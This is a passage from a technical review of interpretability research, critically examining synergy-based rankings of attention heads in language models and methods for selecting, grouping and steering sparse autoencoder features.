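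Shuffling the labels among the recordings removes any relation between activity and label but keeps the number of recordings and how often each value occurs. The average information estimate over many shuffles approximates the bias, which is about 0.006 bits for A and 0.19 bits for B. Subtracting the bias leaves about 0.10 bits for A and zero for B, which ranks them correctly. Riedl and Rosas describe a correction of this kind for measures of synergy over time. Shuffle correction is less accurate for strongly dependent components, because the bias under independence differs from the bias under dependence.

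The same test would show whether the BERT values reflect a ceiling. If nearly every symbol is unique, shuffling one head's symbols among the examples would leave the mutual information near 6.215, and using only 250 examples would lower it to about ln 250, or 5.52. Mutual information from a real dependence well below the ceiling would fall nearly to zero after shuffling but change little with the number of examples.

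## Synergy rankings of attention heads in language models

Even in a large language model, researchers can score every pair of components and average each component's scores. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut to rank attention heads and expert modules from most synergistic to most redundant. After damaging or retraining components from different parts of the ranking, the paper concludes that the synergistic ones are a primary driver of performance and generalisation. However, the ranking closely follows depth in the network, so the results may show only that middle layers matter.

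### From recorded activity to a ranking

The researchers used 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and social understanding. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the norm, or length, of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the norms of the expert modules' outputs instead.

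A transformer has no single natural clock, so they treated each generated token as one time step. For two heads with norms A and B, the starting point is how much the current norms reveal about the next ones:

I(Aₜ, Bₜ; Aₜ₊₁, Bₜ₊₁)

Mediano and colleagues extended PID to this case with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which classifies information at both the current step and the next as redundant, unique to A, unique to B, or synergistic. Information in any of these four forms now can take any of the four at the next step, which gives 16 parts. For example, information that only A carries now but both heads carry at the next step belongs to one of the parts that represent copying.

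The ranking uses two of the 16 parts. Persistent redundancy is information that is redundant at both steps, and persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at both. Suppose S is a fair bit that stays the same from one step to the next. If both heads equal S, the pair has one bit of persistent redundancy. If head A is a new random bit at every step and head B is the XOR of A and S, neither head predicts anything by itself, but together they reveal S at both steps, so the pair has one bit of persistent synergy.

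Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged both quantities over time steps, prompts and all the pairs that include a given head. They ranked the heads by each average and subtracted:

score = rank by synergy − rank by redundancy

A head can score high without unusual synergy, because the score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. Among 101 heads, one with middling synergy (rank 51) and the least redundancy (rank 1) scores 50, the same as one with the most synergy (rank 101) and middling redundancy (rank 51). Ranks also don't show the size of the differences between heads.

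### Results of the ranking

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers had the highest average scores and the early and late layers the lowest. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite followed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core", after a similar arrangement that Luppi and colleagues reported in the human brain in 2022. To compare models of different sizes, they rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the rescaled scores show where synergy peaks but not how pronounced the peak is.

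In Pythia-1B, a language model with public snapshots from different stages of training, the earliest snapshots had no clear pattern of synergy scores across layers. The peak in the middle layers emerged gradually as training went on, so the transformer's design alone doesn't produce it. But training changes the middle layers in many ways, and any of these changes could affect both their scores and their importance.

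The first causal test was cumulative ablation. The researchers deactivated heads or experts in order of score, and separately in five random orders, and measured

divergence = average over tokens of D(intact model's probabilities ‖ ablated model's probabilities)

where the probabilities are those for the next token and D is the KL divergence. Both models read the response that the intact model had written, so one changed word could not lead to further differences later on. In all four models tested, ablation in synergy order changed the output more than ablation in random order. The researchers treat divergence as a proxy for performance, but it measures change rather than harm. An ablation that corrected a mistake would also raise it.

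The second test measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The researchers took the 25% of heads with the highest scores and added random noise to the weights that compute their queries and the weights that carry their output into the running vector. For DeepSeek, they added noise to all the weights of the chosen experts. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the synergistic components, less with random ones and least with the redundant ones.

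A third experiment tried to improve a model instead of damaging it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours the more successful ones. They updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, with a Hedges' g of about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half. Hedges' g is

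g = c × (difference between the two means) / (pooled standard deviation)

where c corrects for small samples and is about 0.90 for two groups of five. It measures the gap in units of the variation between runs, not in points of accuracy. If the standard deviation were half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 would be a gap of about 0.8 points, and a g of 5.0 a gap of about 2.8.

With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over a random half is much less certain than the advantage over the redundant half. If runs varied about equally in all three conditions, the random half also beat the redundant half by a g of about 3.6. A random half contains about half of the synergistic heads, which was apparently enough for most of the gain. The researchers also took the best of six checkpoints from each run, judged by MATH accuracy itself,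 which favours whichever condition fluctuates most.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, produced no significant difference between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say this is because supervised training tends to promote memorisation, while reinforcement learning tends to promote generalisation. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the two kinds of training used different datasets.

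### Synergy or depth?

A simple model shows how depth alone could produce these results. Suppose a network has 30 layers of ten heads each. Ablating a head does 3 units of damage in the ten middle layers and 1 unit elsewhere, whatever its synergy, and the damage adds up. Every head in the middle layers has a higher synergy score than every head outside them. Ablating 75 of the 300 heads then gives:

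| Heads ablated | Number from the middle layers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest synergy scores | 75 | 225 |
| Random, whole network | 25 on average | 125 |
| Lowest synergy scores | 0 | 75 |
| Random, middle layers only | 75 | 225 |

The first three rows reproduce the order found on MATH, even though synergy makes no difference between two heads in the same layer. Only the last row, a control matched by layer, shows this. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared synergistic heads with redundant and random ones, but they describe no control matched by layer for any of the three experiments, so the gains from reinforcement learning could equally come from training the middle of the network.

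The control that Eswar and colleagues applied to attribution scores would also suit the synergy ranking. It would remove the same number of heads from each layer as removal by synergy rank, but choose them at random within the layer. Other tests would be to rank the heads of each layer separately, or to rank heads by their distance from the middle layer, which requires no recordings.

The closest thing to a replication is *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which applied nearly the same procedure to ten problems from GSM8K, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Zhang, Shen and colleagues call persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and subtract the average values instead of their ranks. In three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, they zeroed heads cumulatively and measured accuracy on GSM8K.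 They report that accuracy fell faster when they started with the highest-scoring heads than with the lowest, with random order generally in between. They left out the first and last layers, which removes one obvious effect of depth, but they drew the random heads from all the remaining layers, so this study also lacks a random control matched by layer.

The same study contains evidence that middle layers matter regardless of how their heads score. Zhang and colleagues skipped one whole layer s at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer l added to the running vector:

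D(s, l) = ‖normal update of l − update of l with s skipped‖ / ‖normal update of l‖

Skipping a middle layer tended to cause the largest changes. This was also true when the layer was skipped only while the model read the prompt, and when its contribution was subtracted from the input of a single later layer. None of these tests uses a synergy score. If middle layers influence later computation more than other layers do, a ranking that puts their heads first will tend to favor heads whose removal damages the model, even if it orders the heads within each layer at random.

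Zhang and colleagues also studied what the middle layers represent. They gave the models sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, using one set of words for some sequences and an entirely different set for others. Classifiers trained to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary worked best on the other when they used the updates from middle layers. These layers seem to represent relations between words independently of the words themselves, which may be why mathematical reasoning depends on them. Synergy between heads could be part of the mechanism. If so, the more synergistic heads should matter more than others in the same layer, but neither study tests this.

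Some evidence also counts against a simple depth explanation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which removing middle layers did little harm to models, and one suggesting that early layers contribute more. If early heads matter more, a random control drawn from the whole network is harder to beat, which makes the result in favour of synergy more impressive. The researchers respond that the tasks in the pruning studies may not have required much integration of information. Their own prompts range from correcting grammar to imaginative writing, so they could have checked whether the output changed more on the harder categories, but they don't report that comparison.

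The pattern across layers is also less regular in the second study. The synergistic region lies in the early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B and covers a broader range in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, high and low scores alternate across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma3-12B the pattern is noisy. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as support because the peak is never in the outermost layers, but that is a weak prediction, since most layers of a deep model are neither first nor last. The Llama result is more useful because removing the highest-scoring heads still did the most damage, even though scores don't rise and fall smoothly across the layers. Distance from the middle may therefore not explain all of the damage, though differences between neighbouring layers still could.

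The interventions may also bias the results towards the middle layers. Adding noise to the weights that carry a head's output into the running vector disturbs that vector in proportion to the head's activity. The running vector usually grows as successive layers add to it, so a disturbance of the same size matters less in a late layer, where many of the redundant heads are. Matching the size of the disturbance would remove this problem. Neither study reports mean ablation, which suits a score based on variation better than zeroing does.

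Riedl and Rosas nevertheless describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. Rosas is also a co-author of the original study. In their own guidelines, Riedl and Rosas are more cautious. They recommend a null model and an ablation for rankings of this kind, and they warn that synergy in recorded activity is not the same as synergy under intervention. A large effect from ablating a head can show that the head matters, but not that it matters because of its interaction with other heads.

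### What the norm leaves out

The norm measures the size of a head's output but not its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular, yet both have a norm of 5. A head that copies names could produce a different vector for every name, all with the same norm, and it would then have no synergy or redundancy with any other head. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also take the norm before the output projection, so it doesn't measure how strongly the head writes to the running vector. They acknowledge that a single number is a simplification and suggest measures that account for direction.

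The norm is also harder to interpret for expert modules, because an expert's series may largely reflect when the router selected it. Similar results for attention heads and experts are therefore weaker evidence of a general principle than they would be if the norm meant the same thing for both.

The original study also omits feedforward blocks in all but the mixture-of-experts model, although they contain a large share of a transformer's parameters. The study lists this as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues scored the feedforward blocks of each layer separately, again using norms. In Qwen3-8B, redundancy was more prominent in the earlier layers, and synergy increased gradually towards the later middle layers. The peak became sharper only when they combined the feedforward output with the attention output. The location of the core therefore depends partly on which components researchers record.

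### Persistent synergy between independent heads

Published accounts differ on how the original study defined redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for I_min, while Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI. The accounts may differ because the names were confused, since Zhang and colleagues, who used the public ΦID software, state that they used MMI but write it with the symbol I_min.

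The choice of redundancy measure can change the amount of synergy, as it did for the two neurons that each recognise one of three classes. Riedl and Rosas call MMI the canonical choice for Gaussian variables, but only an upper bound on redundancy in general. They advise researchers to repeat an analysis with a redundancy measure from a different family and another time interval. The original study describes one redundancy measure and an interval of one token.

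A more serious problem with MMI follows from the formula that Zhang and colleagues give. Suppose heads A and B are independent fair bits, and each stays the same from one step to the next. Each head predicts its own future perfectly and reveals nothing about the other, so the heads do not interact. To find the 16 parts, ΦID first computes the information that one form of source provides about one form of target. Under MMI, this is the smallest mutual information between any listed source and any listed target. In the table, "each head" means that both A and B are listed, so the minimum is taken over both.

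| Now | Each head next | A next | B next | A and B together next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These values overlap, so ΦID adds and subtracts them to isolate each part. For persistent synergy, the four corners count positively and add up to 4. The four values in the centre, where a single head predicts a single head, also count positively and add up to 2. The remaining eight count negatively and add up to 4. The result is

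persistent synergy = 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 bits

Persistent redundancy, in the top left corner, is zero. Two heads that don't interact therefore have the highest possible persistent synergy for a pair of bits, twice that of the XOR pair. The total is still the correct 2 bits because four of the other parts are negative. I_min probably doesn't avoid the problem, because it also gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy when a target consists of two independent bits.

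The same calculation applies to continuous norms. Each head's current norm provides some information about its next value, and if two heads are independent, their persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller of these two amounts. A head whose norm changes slowly and is nearly independent of other heads' norms would therefore rank near the top. The Gaussian estimator that Zhang and colleagues used would give the XOR pair a score of zero but would still give two slowly changing independent heads a high score.

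It is unknown how much this effect contributes to the published rankings, but a simple null model would help to measure it. For each pair, a researcher could take one head's series from one prompt and the other's from a different prompt. This removes any interaction within a response but preserves each series' persistence. If the scores hardly change, they don't measure interaction. Riedl and Rosas similarly recommend comparing synergy in time series with shuffled data, because a series whose past values predict its future values can produce apparent synergy. A ranking of individual heads by how well each one's norm predicts its own next value would be another useful comparison.

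The low end of the ranking may be easier to interpret. Persistent redundancy under MMI is the smallest of the four amounts of information that the two heads provide about their own and each other's next values, so it is positive only if all four are. Heads in early and late layers may have high redundancy because their norms respond to the same properties of the current word, such as whether it is punctuation. Such dependence through a shared input wouldn't show that one head can replace another.

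### Two meanings of a redundant head

In these rankings, a redundant head is one whose norm has a lot in common with the norms of other heads. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "redundant" differently in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*. In their study of models that answer questions about images, they distinguish heads that have little effect from heads that respond little to their inputs.

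To find heads with little effect, they replace a head's output with random noise that has the same mean and covariance, and compare the running vector before and after. Their similarity measure is

Sim(a, b) = (1 + cosine of the angle between a and b) / 2

and the effect of a head is 1 − Sim. A head is "causally redundant" if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer. Comparing heads only with others in the same layer avoids the depth problem. But the threshold is very strict. Effects cannot be negative, so if a layer has an average of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold is −0.002 and no head can fall below it. The test also measures the change immediately after the layer, not the change in the model's answer.

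Qin and colleagues look for heads that respond little to their inputs. They replace the image tokens, the text tokens or both with noise, and measure how similar the head's output remains to its normal output. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 with the image replaced, 0.7 with the text replaced and 0.6 with both replaced. The total information is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The language part is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the visual part is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 is the synergy score. They call a head "information redundant" if its total is more than three standard deviations below the average for all heads.

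They apply the causal filter first because, as they put it, a head can contain rich information patterns and still have negligible influence on the output. The unused copy of Y is an extreme case. The synergy rankings have no such filter, so a head could rank at the top without affecting any later computation.

Qin and colleagues also use "synergy" in a different sense. They say that their score is not a true measure of synergy, and they hardly use it to classify heads. Their synergy heads are the ones left after they identify heads that depend unusually strongly on the image or on the text. These remaining heads are mixed, and the definition does not require that image and text provide information only in combination.

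These mixed heads were useful for steering. When a model was about to describe something that wasn't in the picture, the balance between visual and language information in these heads tended to shift. The number and strength of the purely visual and purely language heads were not strongly related to such errors. Qin and colleagues therefore rescale the contributions of image and text tokens inside the mixed heads:

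image factor = α / (current visual share)

text factor = (1 − α) / (current language share)

In the example above, the visual share is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. With a target α of 0.5, the image contribution is multiplied by 1.5 and the text contribution by 0.75.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 51.0% to 36.9%. Accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 84.0% to 88.5%. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the share of faulty captions fell from 25.0% to 23.1%. Setting the target too high made the results worse again. Lowering the visual share could also introduce errors into answers that had been correct.

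These experiments provide stronger evidence that the balance between image and text is a causal factor than that the heads are classified correctly. For many heads, whatever their type, giving more weight to the image might reduce such errors. Rescaling random heads from the same layers by the same factors would show how much the choice of heads contributes.

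## Choosing and grouping sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have more reason to use dependence scores on SAE features than on any other component, because there are so many features. One public set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, has about 16,000 features on each of 26 layers, or more than 400,000 in all. Each feature is off on most tokens, so researchers can record it as on or off and count how often it is on. Counting pairs takes little more work. A layer of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, but if 50 features are active on a token, only the 1,225 pairs among them need their counts raised.

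### Counting features that fire together

Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and on 50 of those tokens they fire together (invented counts):

| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A off | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the features were independent, they would fire together about once. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. With n₁₁ for the tokens on which both are on, n₀₀ for those on which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ for the other two cells,

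φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the four row and column totals)

Here φ is 490,000 / 990,000, or 0.49, but the mutual information is only 0.025 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either feature, which is 0.081 bits for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens. Two such features reach this maximum if they always fire together.

Two common features that each fire on half of the tokens and agree on 60% of all tokens have a φ of only 0.20, but their mutual information of 0.029 bits would rank them above the rare pair. Dividing the mutual information by the smaller of the two features' entropies corrects the ranking, giving 0.31 for the rare pair and 0.03 for the common one.

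Phi can also understate how closely two features are related. If A fires on 1,000 tokens and B fires on just 100 of those, φ is 0.30, even though B never fires without A. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens but never together, φ is −0.01, close to the value of 0 for independent features. Features that serve the same function in different contexts would therefore look unrelated.

### Groups of features

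Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used such counts to cluster the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which features fired within the same block of 256 tokens and tried several measures of co-occurrence. Features that fired in the same blocks also tended to have similar directions, and phi gave the closest match between clusters based on co-occurrence and clusters based on direction. One large cluster fired mainly on code and mathematics, as one would expect if the dependence came from a shared input. The study did not ablate the clusters, so it does not show what they do in the model.

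In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether a group of SAE features represents a single thing that needs more than one dimension. They grouped features by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activity using one group at a time, and looked at it in two dimensions. If some choice of axes makes the two coordinates independent, the group is reducible: it splits into two one-dimensional features. They tested for this by computing the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations of the axes.

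The minimum over rotations matters because dependence can come from the choice of axes. Four equally common points at the corners of a square have zero mutual information between their coordinates when the axes are parallel to the sides, but one bit when the axes run along the diagonals. Seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle, like the days of the week, have at least 1.95 bits in every rotation. Two features that never fire together also have dependent coordinates, but they don't form a single two-dimensional feature, so a second test excludes such mixtures.

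The search revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The causal test covered days and months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the researchers replaced only the circular part of the hidden state with the value for a different day. In the early layers, this changed the answer nearly as well as replacing the layer's entire activity, which is good evidence that the models use the circle. But the researchers fitted the circles for this test directly to the hidden states, so they did not test the SAE groups themselves.

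Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, intervened on a group of SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B. They ranked the features by how much more active each one was when the model gave its usual philosophical answers to introspective questions than on other answers. Three of the selected features had nearly perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one of these three left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text.

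A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts after joint suppression, and in 6 of 2,400 after the researchers pushed the hidden state equally far in random directions. The size of the push alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. The result is weaker evidence that these three features are special, because random directions are not SAE features and the texts came from no more than six prompts. Comparing these features with other sets of three would be a stricter test. The pushes were also large, well over half the hidden state's usual length.

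### Choosing features by correlation with success

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) ranks features by the correlation between their activity during generation and the correctness of the model's answer. It then adds each chosen feature's direction, multiplied by the feature's average activity on correct answers, to the running vector at every generated token. One version steers with the single best feature in the model, another with the best feature of each layer, and a third with only those per-layer features that improve results on validation data.

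The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B in per cent. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and HarmBench measures how often the model refuses harmful requests.

| Selection | MMLU | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 59.5 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Best feature in the model | 53.0 | 62.4 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Best feature of each layer | 55.5 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 40.3 |
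| Same, keeping those that helped | 54.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Mutual information | 55.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 | not tested |

The version that skips the validation step produced the main gains, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, so correlation alone was enough to find a useful set of features on these tasks. On GSM8K, the same version lowered average accuracy by 14 points, and its results varied widely between runs. The validation step prevented most of that loss but produced no gain.

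The validation step also shows how often a high correlation leads to a useful intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 selected features passed for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU and only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version. In Gemma, 7 of 25 passed for BBQ. The same selection rule therefore picked mostly useful features for some tasks but few for others, and only the intervention could show which tasks were which.

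Cho and colleagues conclude that correlation selects features better than mutual information does, and they attribute this to the linear design of SAEs. The evidence for a difference is weak. On MMLU and HarmBench, the gap between mutual information and the best feature of each layer is only slightly larger than its standard error over five runs, and on the ambiguous BBQ questions mutual information did better. A linear decoder also doesn't imply that a feature's activity is linearly related to success.

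Some of the selected features may improve the form of the answer more than its substance. Many of those chosen for multiple-choice tasks relate to structured output. Features selected on MMLU raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, from 14.0% to 19.7%, a larger gain than features selected on MMLU-Pro itself produced. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, steering made almost no difference. A feature can affect accuracy by helping the model answer in the right format, without being part of how the model recalls facts.

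### Designing a direction from firing rates

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores how well a feature distinguishes two sets of texts. If the feature fires with probability p in one set and q in the other, the mutual information between its firing and the set is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy of an on/off variable with the given probability. Rarity limits this score as well. A feature that fires on 1% of one set and never on the other gets 0.005 bits, while one that fires on 60% and 40% gets 0.029.

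Morise selects features one at a time instead of taking those with the highest scores. It sums j over all features to measure the distance between the model's normal activity and a target set, then estimates how a push along each feature's direction would change every firing rate. At each step it adds the feature expected to reduce the sum most, rejecting any that would move the activity too far from ordinary text. The method uses the SAE's weights as well as recorded activity, so it takes some account of what a push does. But it estimates the change only at the layer where the push occurs, not in the later layers that produce the answer.

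The model had to write a question about a topic, and steering alone determined which of seven kinds of question it should ask, such as one about causes or alternatives. Another language model judged the results. In Gemma 2 9B, steering at layer 31 produced the intended kind 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for another steering method, which ranks features by the standardised difference in their activity, and 82% for an instruction in the prompt. Most of the advantage over the other steering method comes from questions about scope, where the rates were 92.5% and 59.5%. At layer 20, the two steering methods were about equal, at 86.5% and 85.8%. The steering rates are the best over many steering strengths, so they overstate how well both methods perform.

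In a separate experiment on safety, the features that Morise's method preferred showed no unusually large difference in firing rate between harmless and harmful answers. Of the ten most influential, four fired on obviously relevant text, such as refusals. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" that steer a conversation more generally. Ranking features by the difference in firing rates would have placed many of these low.

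### What switches a feature on and what it changes

An SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights e determine when it fires, and the decoder direction d determines what it adds to the running vector x:

activity: z = ReLU(e · x + b)

effect of adding c × d: approximately c × (d · gradient of F at x)

effect of setting z to zero: approximately −z × (d · gradient of F at x)

A dependence score uses only z and the label, but the effect of steering depends on d and on how the later layers respond to it. The gradient measures that response, which the recordings don't include. Training often makes e and d similar, but it doesn't make the later layers sensitive to d.

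Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tests separately whether an SAE recovers a concept's direction and whether the matching feature fires when the concept is present. The test used a toy network with known concepts, which compressed 32 inputs into eight dimensions, and 22 of them survived. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activity and counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with some decoder direction. A well-trained SAE recovered all 22, but two of the matching features never fired when their concept was present. A deliberately poor SAE recovered 18, and three of the matching features never fired when their concept was present. An earlier run found 17 such features out of 22, but it counted every concept's closest match, however weak, and only one of those 17 reached a cosine of 0.90.

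The two failures in the good SAE have a geometric cause. Suppose the network stores concept P as the direction d and concept Q as −d. Suppose also that a single SAE feature has no bias, and that its encoder weights e and decoder direction both equal d. When only P is present, e · x is 1 and the feature fires. When only Q is present, e · x is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so ablating the feature does nothing to Q. But the feature still lies on Q's line, so subtracting d from the running vector adds Q. Bal found five such pairs, in which ablation had no effect on the concept but steering the feature changed it 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs.

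Bal then tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a closely matching feature, and one of those features never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

A feature's label can also be misleading when the feature does fire. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose most active texts contained disclaimers, such as the model saying it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When they steered the model strongly in the feature's direction, none did. At half that strength, the model sometimes wrote coherently as a contemplative philosopher instead.

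### Predicted and measured effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the mismatch in four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them. For each feature, they fitted a line relating its activity on the last token to the log-probability of the right answer. The slope, or regression coefficient, is the change in log-probability predicted from the recordings for one unit of steering. They compared the slope with a gradient estimate, and compared both with the effect of real interventions.

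| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering effect as a share of the coefficient (median) | 0.76% | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Ablations with the sign correctly predicted by gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the sign correctly predicted by regression | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times too large. Many features fire only on earlier tokens, so a regression on the last token predicts zero effect for them. A prediction of zero counts as wrong, so the worse-than-guessing result in the last row doesn't mean that most effects had the opposite sign.

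Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions is the sum of three parts.

1. The response may be curved, so the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity at each prompt.
2. Other activity may change along with the feature from one prompt to the next, while steering changes only the feature. Their example has two identical numbers, of which the output uses only the second. Regression on the first gives a slope of 1, and changing it has no effect, exactly as with the unused copy of Y.
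3. In an ablation, a feature may be most active where the model is most sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on one prompt in ten, where the sensitivity is 2, and is off on the other nine, where the sensitivity is −0.2. Multiplying the two averages predicts an effect of −0.02, but the average effect is −2.

Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that two models can agree on every recorded input and still respond differently to a push in a direction the inputs didn't cover, just as the OR and AND circuits produce identical recordings. In their tests, almost all of the average push lay outside the directions along which the recorded activity varied, partly because each comparison used at most eleven prompts, all with the same answer and length. Such small groups also make regression slopes noisy, though they report that noise doesn't explain the main result.

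The ranking of features matters more for choosing them than the predicted effect sizes. The researchers checked which score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first among features already selected by a statistical test of importance. The gradient estimate did so in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the test statistic in 3, and the regression coefficient in 1. In every combination tested, groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation. Compared with groups chosen by the importance test, they had larger effects on average in three models but smaller ones in Gemma 2 2B. However, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features when the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activity.

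### Predicting side effects

The information that recordings lack is partly available in the weights. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties. Stability is how consistently a push changes the output scores in the same direction across contexts, and collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably. Duan then predicted both from properties known before steering: the geometry of the SAE's weights, how often and how variably a feature fires, which features fire with it, and how its direction affects the output scores if it bypasses the later layers. These are rank correlations between predicted and measured values on features left out of the fit:

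| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, all but activation strength | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Stability, geometry alone | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Collateral, all but activation strength | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Collateral, geometry alone | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The full set predicted collateral better than a feature's firing frequency or the strength of its activity. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours, which had a correlation of 0.47 with collateral. In Pythia and Llama, it was the size of the direct effect on the output scores. This is partly expected, because a push with a large effect will also disturb more features. Co-activation was not the best single predictor in any of these models.

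Duan therefore repeated the comparison on new texts, dividing collateral by the size of the effect. In Llama, features predicted to be clean had a collateral of 0.209 per unit of effect, against 0.281 for those predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, the features predicted to be clean were more stable but did not clearly differ in collateral. In GPT-2 small, they were better on both measures. The predictions are thus useful for avoiding side effects if researchers refit them for each model, but they don't show whether a feature will produce the behaviour the researcher wants.

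### Grouping by contribution instead of activity

One way to account for a feature's effect as well as its activity is to estimate its contribution to the output before looking for groups. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel (a feature map) contributed to the predicted class's score. A very active channel that doesn't affect the score has a contribution of zero, and a channel that lowers the score has a negative contribution. They then trained one SAE on the positive contributions and another on the channels' activity, so that each SAE feature represented a group of channels.

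For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers took the group most correlated with the class and ablated either its channels or all the others. Both approaches therefore selected groups by their dependence on the class, and differed only in what they recorded. Destroying accuracy on a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy, with little effect on other classes.

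Contributions have one advantage in this comparison, because they are computed from the gradient of the predicted class's score and so already contain information about the output. This also means they are not dependence scores. Computing them takes several backward passes per image.

### Features that are always on

A simple rule based on activity can still find features that matter a great deal. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected features of Gemma 2 2B that fired on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, across many different wordings and answers. They set these features to zero together at the last token of the prompt, using only prompts that the model normally answered correctly. For comparison they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fired. One of the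 three SAEs gave these results:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy, selected features | Accuracy, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word that followed a pattern | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Giving the label for certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

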